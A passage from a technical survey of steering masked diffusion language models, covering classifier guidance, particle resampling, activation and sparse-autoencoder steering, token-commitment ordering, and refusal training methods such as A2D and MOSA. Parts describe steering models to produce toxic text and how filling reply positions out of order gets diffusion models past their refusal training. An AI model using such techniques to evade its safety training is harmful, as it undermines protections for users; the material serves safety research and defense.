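Negation can have the same structure as the two bits. Suppose a review reads "The service was □ □", where the first gap is "very" or "not" and the second is "good" or "bad". "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and the other two combinations are negative. If the two words for each gap are equally likely, no single word gives any evidence of the sentiment, so guidance has no effect.

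Guidance works better on real text than in this example, because "very" is more common than "not" in such sentences. If "very" has a probability of 0.9, a review containing "good" is 90 per cent likely to be positive. Guidance at γ = 1 then raises the probability of "good" from 0.5 to 0.9 and the share of positive reviews from 50 to 82 per cent. Stronger guidance can bring that share close to 90 per cent but never above it, because the guide doesn't change the probabilities for the first word, so some reviews still say "not good".

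Separate scoring is exact when the positions are independent and the property's probability is itself a product of one factor per word:

p(y | x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ s₁(x₁) · s₂(x₂) · … · sₙ(xₙ)

The logarithms of the factors then add up over the text. This roughly describes formal vocabulary, the avoidance of listed words, and much of what people call tone, but not subject-verb agreement, negation, or keeping a name consistent throughout.

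In one of Huang and Tang's own samples, the model piled up negative words. Asked for a negative continuation of "Once upon a time", it produced a single sentence with 17 million killings, a theft from the IMF and the destruction of half of London's steel industry.

Guides that follow a gradient, the direction in which the expected score rises fastest, have a related limit. Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues (2026) note in *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* that, for independent positions, the usual quick estimate of this gradient is unbiased when the score is linear, meaning that it is a sum of separate scores for each token. A refinement called ReinMax is also unbiased for quadratic scores, which can depend on whether two tokens agree.

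Even a perfect gradient would not help with the bits. If they are 1 with probabilities a and b, independent draws are equal with probability

a·b + (1 − a)·(1 − b)

At a = b = ½ the gradient is zero, so guidance leaves a and b unchanged. The expression reaches 1 only if the sampler always writes 11 or always writes 00. A single step with separate draws can therefore guarantee agreement only by never writing one of the two valid answers.

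### Scoring whole drafts

The alternative is to score combinations of tokens. *Plug-and-Play Controllable Generation for Discrete Masked Models* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a sampler that draws many complete drafts from the per-position distributions produced by one pass of the language model. It scores each draft as a whole, picks one with probability proportional to its score, then masks part of that draft again and repeats. Scoring many drafts per pass is practical because a pass of the language model usually takes far more compute than a pass of the scorer. About ten passes and around 1,000 drafts were enough in the paper's experiments, which included sequences of integers and proteins.

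On the two bits, this succeeds almost at once because half the drafts have equal bits, and only those receive a positive score. The method works poorly when good drafts are rare. If 20 bits must all be equal, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent drafts qualifies is about 0.2 per cent. Guo and colleagues therefore mask and redraw part of each draft.

### Best of N

The simplest way to steer with whole texts is to write N of them and keep the best. If a property appears in a fraction b of the model's texts, at least one of N independent texts has it with probability

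1 − (1 − b)^N

If 1 per cent of a model's texts have a property, the chance that at least one of 100 texts has it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes 299 texts. If 0.1 per cent of texts have the property, the chance of finding it in 100 texts is under 10 per cent.

Much of that work goes into finishing texts that have already failed by the halfway point. Suppose a text acquires the property in two stages, each with a probability of 10 per cent. Best of 20 then produces a text with the property 18 per cent of the time. If a scorer could detect the first stage, the sampler could stop halfway, discard the texts that had failed it and replace them with copies of those that had passed, keeping 20 in total. This would raise the chance of success to 77 per cent for the same amount of writing.

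### Sequential Monte Carlo and Feynman–Kac steering

Sequential Monte Carlo turns this idea into a general algorithm. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, call their version Feynman–Kac steering, after the mathematics behind it. It aims at the distribution

target(x) ∝ p(x) · e^(λ·r(x))

where r(x) is a reward, such as a classifier's score, and λ is the strength. The algorithm runs as follows:

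1. Start k fully masked texts, known as particles.
2. Let the model continue each particle for some number of steps in its usual way.
3. Give each particle a weight, called a potential, based on the reward its text seems likely to earn.
4. Draw k new particles from the old ones with probabilities proportional to the weights, so that promising texts multiply and poor ones disappear.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the texts are complete.

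The potentials along a particle's path must multiply to e^(λ·r(x)). One option is to set each potential to e raised to λ times the change in estimated reward since the last check. These changes add up to the final reward, so the potentials have the required product. This option favors texts that are improving. Another option uses the highest reward so far, which protects a text that scored well early but left less variety among the particles in tests on images.

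As the number of particles k grows, their distribution approaches the target for any valid potential, but a close match isn't guaranteed with only four or eight. In the text experiments, Singhal and colleagues also returned only the highest-scoring particle, which is suitable for finding one good text but not for sampling from the target distribution.

Their most striking result concerns toxic language, which a developer might want to provoke before release to study it. They used MDLM, a masked diffusion model with 170 million parameters, to write 50-token continuations of 15 prompts. The classifier labelled 0.3 per cent of the unsteered continuations toxic. The last column gives results from a second classifier, which was not used for steering and labelled 1.9 per cent of the unsteered continuations toxic.

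| Method | 4 particles | 8 particles | 8 particles, second classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best of N | 2.2% | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Resampling | 23.0% | 53.4% | 48.3% |
| Resampling, more careful scoring | 37.0% | 64.7% | 51.7% |

Best of N would need between 220 and 350 texts to match 64.7 per cent, depending on whether one calculates from the best-of-eight result or from the base rate of 0.3 per cent. Perplexity hardly changed. The second classifier's lower figure suggests that some of the steered texts pass the first classifier because of its quirks, but the effect is clearly real.

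The advantage of resampling shrinks for common properties. A grammar classifier accepted 28.9 per cent of MDLM's unsteered texts. Resampling with four particles raised this to 69.8 per cent, compared with 59.4 per cent for best of four and 73.1 per cent for best of eight. Someone steering for ordinary fluency may do as well by generating more texts and keeping the best one.

Steering takes considerable compute either way. The sampler ran for about 1,000 steps and checked the MDLM particles 50 times, once every 20 steps, so eight particles took up to 8,000 passes of the model to produce one 50-token text. With that many steps, the model was also writing almost one token at a time. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about steering at the speeds people want from diffusion models.

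### Rewards on half-written text

Everything depends on step 3, where the algorithm has to judge a text that is still full of gaps. If the early score is uninformative, resampling only makes copies at random and loses variety. Singhal and colleagues describe three ways to obtain one:

- Apply the ordinary reward to the model's current best guess at the finished text.
- Draw N completions and average their rewards, as log[(1/N) · Σ e^r].
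- Train a separate scorer on partly corrupted texts.

Better scoring matters. The more careful version in the table above drew 16 completions per check instead of four. With SSD-LM, a 355-million-parameter diffusion model that works on noisy numerical scores instead of masks, a trained scorer raised the toxic share with eight particles from 25.0 to 39.0 per cent. But extra particles helped MDLM more than extra completions did. Its toxic share reached 37.0 per cent with four particles and 16 completions each, and 53.4 per cent with eight particles and four completions each, although the second version needed twice as many passes of the language model.

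When completions are drawn from per-position distributions, each word is again chosen independently of the others, so the words may not fit together. For example, a half-written text may still have both words of the film title masked, with a reward of 1 for a real title. Only 58 per cent of independent completions contain a real title, even if the sampler will later write the words one at a time and get the title right every time. Texts whose remaining gaps depend on one another therefore score too low, and the algorithm may discard a good particle in favor of one that has merely filled in more of its words.

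*Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own probabilities instead of an outside reward. At each step, the sampler multiplies a particle's weight by the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it just wrote. It resamples only when the weights w become so uneven that 1/Σw² drops below half the number of particles. This value equals the number of particles when all weights are the same and falls to 1 when one particle holds all the weight.

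With four particles, this method raised Dream-7B's average score on two mathematics and two programming benchmarks from 51.8 to 56.4 per cent for texts of 512 tokens, and LLaDA-1.5's from 49.4 to 53.0 per cent. It took roughly four times as much computation as the single-run baseline.

Rewarding a model for its own confidence also pushes it towards the answers it already considers most probable. Suppose it writes "Harry" or "Star" with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 and then completes the title correctly. Luo and colleagues return the particle with the largest weight, so they return "Star Wars" only if all four particles chose it, which happens 0.8 per cent of the time instead of 30. They report that entropy measurements rule out a simple collapse into low-variety text, but those measurements don't show whether the model still gives different answers at their original frequencies.

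### Tests against left-to-right models

Resampling plausibly gives diffusion models one advantage over left-to-right models. A reward usually applies to a complete text, and a left-to-right model halfway through has produced only the first half. Singhal and colleagues point out that earlier work on left-to-right models had to either use rewards within a short look-ahead window or train a special scorer for unfinished texts. A diffusion model has a rough draft of the whole text at every step, so an off-the-shelf classifier can score it.

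It is less clear whether this makes diffusion models more controllable in practice. The best direct comparison is by Schiff and colleagues, who applied classifier-free guidance to all three kinds of model. Each model had to generate DNA sequences of 32,768 letters that resembled the DNA of a given species. The table shows how well a separate classifier recognized the intended species, measured by F1 score, where 1 is perfect.

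| Strength γ | Autoregressive | Masked diffusion | Uniform-state diffusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

The diffusion models did this in 512 steps, averaging 64 letters per step. Stronger guidance made the autoregressive model worse and the uniform-state model slightly better. At γ = 3, however, another classifier could easily distinguish all three models' sequences from real DNA.

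Results were more mixed for small molecules. When Schiff and colleagues used the same kind of guidance to steer models toward molecules with many rings, the uniform-state model generated 998 valid molecules out of 1,024, the autoregressive model 441, and the masked model 90. When they steered toward drug-likeness, the counts were 1,014, 946, and 317. These results don't fit the claim that diffusion models in general are easier to steer, since the masked model generated the fewest valid molecules both times.

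It is also unclear how well the uniform-state model's success would carry over to prose. Its vocabulary had 12 symbols for DNA and 40 for molecules. On two English datasets with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, the unsteered uniform-state model had the worst perplexity of the three models. On one of these datasets, its perplexity was 31.3, compared with 27.0 for masked diffusion and 22.3 for the autoregressive model.

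Huang and Tang tested sentiment control in English on 15 prompts. Human judges found the intended sentiment in 84.9 per cent of their diffusion model's texts, compared with 72.8 per cent for PPLM, a 2019 method that steers an autoregressive model without retraining it, and 87.1 per cent for CTRL, an autoregressive model trained with the control built in. The diffusion model also had the highest fluency rating of the five systems tested. These results are respectable, but the baselines are old, and sentiment mostly adds up word by word.

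Singhal and colleagues include an autoregressive model only as a baseline for fluency. Without steering, GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters, had a perplexity of 14.1, and the grammar classifier accepted 87.6 per cent of its texts. Under resampling with four particles, MDLM's best perplexity was 40.3 and its best acceptance rate was 69.8 per cent, each with a different reward. SSD-LM, which is the same size as GPT-2 Medium, beat it on each measure when the reward targeted that measure, but GPT-2 Medium was not steered towards either.

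None of these comparisons involves steering a current diffusion model and an autoregressive model of similar size towards the same property in ordinary prose, using the same classifier and amount of computation. Best of N would be the natural method to try first, because it works the same way on both models and requires only their finished texts.

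## Steering by internal activations and by the choice of what to commit

Guidance and resampling don't change the model's internal computation. A developer who has the weights can also change the model's activations while it makes predictions, and one who controls the sampler can change which predictions become permanent. Neither approach requires retraining.

### Activations and steering directions

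A transformer passes its text through a stack of layers, 28 in Dream-7B and 32 in LLaDA-8B. At every layer, each position has an activation, which is a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer adds to the numbers in these lists, and the model computes the probability distribution for each position from the final lists.

Texts that share a property tend to have something in common in their activations, so a developer can look for the property by comparing averages. Aigueperse, Buurmeijer and colleagues (2026), in *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation*, ran 5,000 negative and 5,000 positive Amazon reviews through LLaDA and averaged each group's activations at a range of layers. The difference between the two averages is a steering direction, v. While the model writes, the developer adds a multiple of it to the activations:

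v = average for negative reviews − average for positive reviews

new activation = activation + α · v

This method is called DiffMean, and α sets its strength. A second method, Activation Transport, also accounts for how widely each number varies within each group. Suppose one number in the list averages 2 in positive reviews, with a standard deviation of 1, and 5 in negative reviews, with a standard deviation of 2. A value of 3 is one standard deviation above the positive average, so its counterpart among negative reviews is 7. At a strength of 0.35, Activation Transport moves the number 35 per cent of the way from 3 to 7, to 4.4. DiffMean with α = 1 would add 3 whatever the starting value.

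### Sparse autoencoders

A difference between averages contains everything that separates the two groups. If negative reviews mention refunds more often, the direction pushes the text towards refunds as well as towards negativity. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to split activations into separate concepts without any labelled examples. It turns an activation x into a long list of features h, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the few that remain:

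h = ReLU(W₁ · x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂ · h + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b so that the rebuilt x̂ comes as close as possible to x with only a few active features. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, and a developer can steer the model by adding that direction to the activations, as with DiffMean.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 features each on Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B in *DLM-Scope*. To check that the features keep the information the model needs, they replaced the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions. This usually worsens a left-to-right model's predictions, but in Dream's early layers it slightly improved predictions of hidden words when few features were active. The improvement was absent or much weaker in the left-to-right model they compared.

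The features have no names at first, so a language model describes each one from the passages that activate it most, and a judge model uses the description to predict which other passages will activate it. The judge was right about 13 of 14 passages for a feature described as responding to "Internet of Things". For a feature described as responding to the letter "e", the judge predicted that all 14 passages would activate it, but only four did. A developer who steers with a feature should therefore check its effect on the text instead of relying on its description.

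### Repeated interventions and the choice of positions

In a left-to-right model, every activation comes from a word already in the text. A masked diffusion model also has activations at masked positions, which reflect its prediction for the missing word. Wang and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on masked and visible positions.

Steering also works differently in a diffusion model, because the model processes the whole text again at every step. A left-to-right model computes each position once, so steering changes each position once. A diffusion model that writes 30 tokens, one per step, computes all 30 positions 30 times. Adding the steering direction at all 30 positions in every step makes 900 additions, while adding it only at positions still masked makes 465. Each pass computes the activations afresh from the current text, so earlier additions affect later passes only through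 the tokens they caused the sampler to write.

Wang and colleagues steered all positions in Dream but only the masked ones in LLaDA, so a difference between the two models does not show which choice is better. On Dream, they also tried steering only the 5, 10 or 15 most strongly activated positions per step. In their examples, steering five positions with a feature for audio equipment added one or two related words to a sentence, while steering 15 filled it with mentions of channels and speakers. They give no scores for this comparison.

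### Dream and LLaDA against left-to-right models

The steering score in DLM-Scope has two parts. The concept gain C is the increase in a rating of how strongly the text shows the feature's concept. P is the relative fall in perplexity, so it is negative when steering makes the text less predictable. The score combines them:

S = C + 0.3 · P

For example, if C is 0.35 and perplexity rises from 20 to 27, then P is −0.35 and S is about 0.25. The prompts were neutral openings such as "Once upon a time," and the models wrote 30 tokens. The table compares Dream with Qwen2.5-7B, the left-to-right model whose weights Dream started from.

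| Layer | Qwen, C | Qwen, S | Dream (visible), C | Dream (visible), S | Dream (masked), C | Dream (masked), S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 27 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

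The abstract of *DLM-Scope*, including in the conference version, describes steering in diffusion models as "often outperforming LLM steering". "Often" is accurate, though Qwen beats both versions of Dream at layer 14. The paper's text puts the advantage in deep layers at typically two to ten times, but at layer 23 Dream's better score is only 1.6 times Qwen's, and its other score is about the same as Qwen's. At layer 27, Qwen's score is negative, so a ratio would be meaningless.

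Dream scores higher than Qwen at the first three layers tested because steering damages its fluency less. Qwen's concept gain is at least as large as Dream's at layers 1, 5 and 14, and almost the same at layer 10. At layer 1, steering raised perplexity by 39 per cent for Qwen and by 8 to 11 per cent for Dream. But at layer 14 it raised Dream's perplexity more, by 37 to 64 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for Qwen. Dream's concept gain is clearly larger only in the two deepest layers, and at layer 23 only with the autoencoder trained on masked positions.

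Steering at layer 27 lowered Dream's perplexity, by 18 per cent with the autoencoder trained on visible positions. The steered text may be more fluent, or it may be more repetitive, which also lowers perplexity.

LLaDA scores higher than Llama 3 8B, a left-to-right model of the same size, at layer 1 (0.13 against −2.29) and layer 26 (0.17 to 0.20 against 0.04). The score of −2.29 implies that steering made Llama's perplexity almost nine times as high, so the text probably became incoherent, and weaker steering might have worked better. Wang and colleagues say they used the same range of strengths for both kinds of model, but their list of settings gives only a strength of 2 for Qwen, compared with 1 to 3 for Dream.

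The comparison also relies on sparse autoencoders, which are not the best steering method available for left-to-right models. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods for such models, found that DiffMean steers significantly better than sparse autoencoders, particularly in earlier layers. DLM-Scope therefore shows that autoencoder features often steer Dream better than they steer Qwen, but not that Dream is easier to steer when each model gets the method that suits it.

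Wang and colleagues took autoencoders trained on the base version of Dream and inserted them into the instruction-tuned version. These autoencoders worked about as well as ones trained on the instruction-tuned version at every layer tested except layer 27, where they did worse. Layer 27 is also where steering worked best, so a developer who wants to steer there may need a new autoencoder each time the model gets further training.

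In these tests, the model wrote one token per step on average. Wang and colleagues give one example with 10 steps instead of 30, using a feature for upper and lower limits. The text repeated "lower threshold", "upper cutoff" and similar phrases in a single sentence, whereas with 30 steps it mentioned each limit once. This is only one example, but a plausible explanation is that steering pushes several masked positions towards the same concept, while the model chooses the words within each step independently of one another.

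### Steering toward a reference text

Some properties are easier to show than to label. A hotel might have one reply that it considers perfectly warm and want others like it. Avrahami and Nachmani (2026), in *ILRR*, describe a method that steers towards such a reference text without a classifier or any training. Each steered step works as follows:

1. The sampler masks a random part of the reference, to the same degree as the text it is writing.
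2. The model processes both texts side by side.
3. At chosen layers, the method averages the activations of neighboring positions in each text.
4. It adds a multiple of the difference between the two averages to the activations of the new text.

In symbols, with A for the averaging:

new activation = activation + α · (A(reference) − A(new text))

The averaging is meant to blur individual words and keep what neighboring words have in common, such as sentiment. It may also keep the reference's topic, which the hotel would not want. Unlike DiffMean's fixed push, this push shrinks as the new text becomes more like the reference. If one number averages 5 in the reference and 2 in the new text, a strength of 0.5 adds half the difference, or 1.5, and it adds nothing once the averages match.

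A short reference can also guide a longer text. The method compresses the new text's averages to the length of the reference, takes the difference and stretches it back over the full length. It then varies the strength along the text in a wave:

strength at position i = (α/2) · [1 + cos(2πf·i/N)]

where N is the length of the new text and f the number of waves. Some stretches get the full push and others almost none, which keeps the method from forcing the same few signals on every sentence.

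Avrahami and Nachmani tested the method on LLaDA and MDLM, mainly for sentiment and toxicity. They report that it produced text with the intended property 10 to 60 percentage points more often than other methods, with comparable computation. The range is too wide to predict the gain for a new property. The extra pass over the reference roughly doubles the computation in each steered step when the two texts are equally long, although the two passes can run in parallel.

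### When to intervene

In their review of earlier work, Aigueperse and colleagues report that Shnaidman and colleagues (2025) found that steering had the most effect in the early steps and in the middle-to-late layers. The strong effect of early steps fits the way masked models write, since a token committed early affects every later prediction. It also fits Wang and colleagues' finding that when Dream's sampler chose positions by confidence or entropy, the sets of strongest features at masked positions changed most in the early steps and then settled. But the single strongest feature at each position mostly stayed the same throughout.

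High leverage is not always a reason to push hard, since strong early guidance did harm in Rojas and colleagues' calculation.

### Choosing which tokens to commit

A sampler can steer a text without changing the model's predictions, by choosing which ones to keep. Left-to-right models don't allow this because they write in a fixed order. The order matters even when there is no steering target. Wang and colleagues tested Dream on 800 GSM8K questions, writing one token per step. It answered 8 per cent correctly when it filled positions in random order and 59 per cent when it filled the lowest-entropy positions first.

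Aigueperse and colleagues split the sampler's choice into two parts: the commitment order, which ranks the masked positions, and the commitment budget, which is the number of tokens to commit in a step. Standard samplers set both without regard to the property the developer wants.

To make the order depend on the target, the sampler first fills every mask with its top token, which gives a complete draft. A classifier scores the draft. The sampler then deletes one of the provisional tokens and scores the draft again, and repeats this for each of them. The contribution of the token at position i is the drop in score:

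Δᵢ = score of the draft − score of the draft without token i

The sampler rescales the contributions at each step so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. It then ranks each position by a mixture of the model's confidence qᵢ and the rescaled contribution Δ̄ᵢ:

rankᵢ = λ · qᵢ + (1 − λ) · Δ̄ᵢ

At λ = 1 this is ordinary confidence ranking. Suppose the draft of a reply is "We are sorry you disliked the room" and three of its words are still masked in the text. With invented numbers, the ranking might look like this:

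| Word | Confidence | Contribution to warmth | Rank at λ = 1 | Rank at λ = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| room | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| sorry | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

With confidence ranking, the sampler commits "the" first, and the next pass may still replace "sorry" with "surprised". At λ = 0.75, the sampler commits "sorry" immediately, and the model has to make the rest of the reply fit that word.

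The deletion test measures a word's effect in context, an advantage over the guides in the previous section that multiply separate scores. In "The service was not bad", deleting "not" turns praise into a complaint, so "not" gets a high contribution. But the test computes this score from the current draft. Once "not" is permanent, a later pass may change "bad" to "good", which produces a complaint, and the sampler can no longer remove "not". The test also undervalues repeated evidence. If a draft contains two apologies, deleting either one may hardly change the score, so neither gets priority.

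### Target score against perplexity

Aigueperse and colleagues tested the order on LLaDA-8B and repeated two of the tests on Dream-7B. In one, the models continued 300 product reviews, and the target was negative sentiment. In the other, they summarized 300 dialogues, and the target was a separate model's estimate of the probability that the dialogue supports the summary. Each text had 60 tokens, and the sampler committed one per step. Each cell gives the average target score, then the perplexity.

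| Test, no activation steering | λ = 1 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA, sentiment | 0.35, 9.5 | 0.48, 9.6 | 0.53, 10.5 | 0.63, 10.6 |
| Dream, sentiment | 0.30, 7.0 | 0.41, 7.4 | 0.52, 7.8 | 0.71, 8.0 |
| LLaDA, summaries | 0.31, 22.5 | 0.34, 23.8 | 0.43, 25.1 | 0.54, 26.6 |
| Dream, summaries | 0.34, 22.4 | 0.39, 23.5 | 0.47, 25.0 | 0.60, 27.3 |

Giving more weight to the target raised both the target score and the perplexity every time. A developer can therefore adjust λ to trade one against the other, at least on these tasks. The pattern also held for a third target, subjectivity, and for image captions. On LLaDA, a random order reached a sentiment score of only 0.41 at a perplexity of 13.1, while ignoring confidence with λ = 0 reached 0.70 at a perplexity of 12.5. Abandoning confidence ranking therefore does not by itself explain the gains.

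The method works alongside activation steering. DiffMean alone raised LLaDA's sentiment score from 0.35 to 0.50, and adding the order at λ = 0.5 raised it to 0.80. Aigueperse and colleagues tested DiffMean at only one strength, so these results don't show which of the two is stronger. They leave a comparison with stronger activation steering to future work.

An independent sentiment classifier's scores for the same texts also rose as λ fell, from 0.26 to 0.40 on LLaDA and from 0.22 to 0.40 on Dream, so the gains don't come only from the first classifier's quirks. The sizes of the gains aren't comparable between the two classifiers because only the second has a "neutral" category. The averages exclude texts with a perplexity above 100, so they may understate the damage to fluency.

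As with guidance, text can score high because it contains many negative words. One image caption that scored nearly 1 for negative sentiment described a "small, insignificant, dry, dirty, and possibly dead plant".

Scoring all the deletions made generation 49 per cent slower on LLaDA, although the number of steps was the same. A 60-token text requires 1,890 versions of the draft. This number grows roughly with the square of the length, so a 256-token text would require about 33,000.

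The same extra time would allow best of N an average of 1.49 texts per prompt. On LLaDA, this reached a sentiment score of 0.48 at a perplexity of 10.9, both worse than the order at λ = 0.75. On Dream, the two methods did almost equally well on sentiment. For summaries, the order did slightly better on LLaDA, and on Dream it reached the same score at a lower perplexity. The comparison isn't exact, because best of N needs random draws while the order experiments always took the top token. At λ = 0.5, the order's lead in target score was larger in all four tests, but its summaries lost more fluency than those from best of N.

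### Choosing how many tokens to commit

For the budget, Aigueperse and colleagues went back to confidence ranking and let the sampler commit one, two or three tokens per step. The number depends on how well the current draft scores on the target and how confident the model is. The sampler converts both into percentiles, s and h, by comparing them with drafts from the same third of generation on a separate set of prompts. It then calculates

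z = (1 − λ) · s + λ · h

and commits one token if z is below 1/3, two if it is below 2/3 and three otherwise. Suppose a draft beats 80 per cent of the comparison drafts on the target but only 20 per cent on confidence. The sampler commits three tokens at λ = 0, two at λ = 0.5 and one at λ = 1. With λ = 0, it therefore hurries to make a draft permanent while the draft has the desired property.

Writing more tokens per step reduces fluency by itself, so a fair baseline must be equally fast. Aigueperse and colleagues used a schedule that draws its budget at random, regardless of the text, and takes almost the same average number of steps. The table gives the results for LLaDA's sentiment test without activation steering.

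| Budget | Target score | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always one token | 0.35 | 9.5 |
| Random, matched in steps | 0.37 | 17.1 |
| Driven by target, λ = 0 | 0.51 | 18.7 |
| Mixed, λ = 0.5 | 0.39 | 15.6 |
| Driven by confidence, λ = 1 | 0.33 | 12.5 |

Compared with the random schedule, the budget driven by the target raised the target score by 0.14 and perplexity by 1.6 points. In 45 comparisons, covering 15 combinations of model, target and activation steering at three values of λ each, no adaptive budget was worse than its random counterpart on both measures. Aigueperse and colleagues call this "competitive", which is a modest standard. By their rounded figures, the adaptive budget was better on both measures in six comparisons, and in nearly all the others it was better on one and worse on the other. Results for Dream were similar to those for LLaDA. The budget added only 8.5 per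 cent to the running time in the setting they timed.

On the same test, faster generation raises perplexity more than any change to λ, the parameter that controls commitment order. In the timed setting, the budgets averaged about 33 steps for 60 tokens, or 1.8 tokens per step. At a similar pace, the random schedule in the table has almost twice the perplexity of writing one token at a time, while lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 in the order experiments raised perplexity by only about a tenth.

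These experiments are weak evidence about heavy parallel writing. The order experiments committed one token per step and the budget experiments never more than three, whereas DiffusionGemma writes around 20 per pass. The deletion test would have a further weakness with larger groups, because it scores each word against a draft in which all the others stay in place. Two words may each look useful but not belong together, as in "Harry Wars".

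In DiffusionGemma, a word that the sampler accepted for its effect on the target could also disappear in the next step. The sampler might then have to favor the same word repeatedly until the block is complete. Aigueperse and colleagues tested only masked models.

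## Training refusals into models that can write in any order

Steering acts on a text while the model writes it, but developers usually get a model to refuse dangerous requests by training it further on refusals such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". In left-to-right models, the effect of this training depends heavily on the first few words of the reply, but a diffusion model doesn't have to write those words first.

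### Why the first words matter

Suppose a left-to-right model is trained to begin 99 per cent of its replies to dangerous requests with "Sorry", and almost always refuses after that word. It will then refuse about 99 per cent of the time, even if training has not changed how it continues after any other first word. Real training seems to work similarly. Qi and colleagues found that safety training affects left-to-right models mainly in the first few tokens of a reply, as Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) explain in *A2D*.

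A diffusion model can write the fortieth word before the first, and some interfaces let a user supply words at any position and have the model fill in the rest. The model then generates an opening that fits the text already there, so a refusal such as "Sorry" may no longer be likely. Several groups have used this flexibility to get answers that the same models normally refuse to give.

Jeung and colleagues measured how long the effect of safety training lasts as LLaDA writes a reply. They took harmful replies to 150 prompts, revealed them one token at a time, and compared the predictions of two safety-trained versions with those of the base model. The predictions differed greatly in the first few steps but soon converged, whether the tokens were revealed from left to right, in order of confidence or at random. Safety training therefore seems to affect mainly the first steps of a diffusion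 model's writing, wherever in the reply those steps fall.

### A2D and the end-of-text signal

A2D trains the model to stop at any position and at any stage. It changes one rule in ordinary masked training:

1. The developer collects prompts with replies. Some replies are harmful and the rest are safe, including safe replies to harmful prompts.
2. For each pair, the training program masks a random share of the reply, as usual.
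3. If the reply is safe, the correct answer at each mask is still the original token. If the reply is harmful, the correct answer at every mask is the end-of-text token, which normally marks where a reply stops.

When the whole reply is masked, the model can use only the prompt. When less is masked, it also receives part of the reply, so it learns to stop even when harmful text is already in place. Jeung and colleagues trained for ten epochs on 3,021 pairs.

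They interpret the result as a classifier inside the language model:

p(end-of-text | context) ≈ p(harmful | context)

p(word | context) ≈ p(not harmful | context) · usual probability of the word

If the context is harmful with probability 0.9, a word that would normally have a probability of 0.5 gets only 0.05.

The choice of token matters because diffusion models already use end-of-text tokens to pad short replies. Jeung and colleagues also tried a reserved symbol and the words "the" and "claim" as the signal. These gave nearly as much protection as the end-of-text token, but lowered LLaDA's score on the MMLU knowledge test from 63.2 per cent to between 55.3 and 60.5.

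The table gives the average success rate of five published attacks on 160 harmful requests. A lower rate means a safer model.

| Added training | LLaDA | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60.2% | 58.4% | 40.2% |
| Full refusal sentences | 51.5% | 49.6% | 36.4% |
| Preference for safe replies over harmful ones | 21.6% | 48.6% | 22.7% |
| A2D | 6.8% | 9.1% | 2.8% |

Training on refusal sentences barely helped, as one would expect if it only strengthens the opening of the response. The idea behind A2D also works outside diffusion models. A left-to-right version lowered the average success rate of four attacks from 27.4 to 4.1 per cent for Qwen2.5 and from 33.8 to 15.0 per cent for Llama 3.1.

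A2D had little effect on ordinary tasks. On mathematics and science questions, LLaDA's average fell from 41.4 to 40.6 per cent and Dream's fell from 57.2 to 55.9. On code, LLaDA's average rose from 32.6 to 35.0 per cent and Dream's stayed at 57.4. But LLaDA's answers in these tests had at most 64 tokens, so the tests wouldn't show whether A2D makes it stop long answers too soon.

The results on false refusals are mixed. Jeung and colleagues report that A2D caused no refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. In their test of 70 long, harmless prompts, only LLaDA-1.5 answered more after the training, rising from 32 to 38. LLaDA fell from 39 to 33, and Dream from 10 to 9. These figures don't support their claim that A2D had the highest compliance across models.

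### Stopping before the first word

The probability of the end-of-text token can also trigger a refusal. After the first pass, the sampler checks this probability at the leftmost masked position and stops without writing anything if it exceeds a threshold. Later positions would be unreliable, because a harmless one-word reply also has end-of-text tokens after the word.

On LLaDA-1.5, a threshold of 0.9 made refusals of 520 harmful requests six times as fast on average, and the model refused 1.6 per cent of the XSTest questions. A threshold of 0.8 made refusals 19.3 times as fast but caused somewhat more false refusals. If a full reply takes hundreds of passes, these speeds imply that the alarm stopped roughly 83 per cent of the harmful requests at the first pass with the 0.9 threshold, and 95 per cent with the 0.8 threshold.

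The probability can also rise later, when a reply that began harmlessly turns harmful. Jeung and colleagues show this in examples, but their speed measurements use only the first pass.

### MOSA and the middle of the reply

Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, put the refusal in the middle of the reply instead. Their method, MOSA, defines the middle as tokens 20 to 60. For each harmful question, it picks one refusal sentence that ends with an end-of-text token and one harmful continuation. It slides each sentence s along the window and keeps the best fit:

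score(s) = max over starting positions k of Σⱼ log p(token sⱼ at position k + j − 1)

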